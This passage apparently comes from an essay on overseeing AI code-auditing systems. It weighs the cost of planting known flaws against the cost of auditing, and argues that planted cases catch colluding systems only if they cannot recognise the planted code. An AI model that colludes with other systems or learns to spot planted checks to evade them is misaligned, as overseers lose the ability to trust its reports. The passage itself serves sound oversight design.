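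At $1,000 for two reports, planting code adds about $17 per real codebase, plus the cost of preparing the planted code. Auditing 24% of agreements at $74,000 per audit would cost almost $18,000 per codebase. Planting also works against colluding systems, because neither can distinguish the real cases from the planted ones.

As with checkers, the systems must not be able to recognise the planted code. Old code in which experts later found serious flaws can supply realistic cases, as long as the systems haven't seen the findings in training. Planted cases can also reveal a shared blind spot, but only for kinds of flaws the principal already knows about. For other kinds, experts still need to occasionally review reports on which the systems agree.
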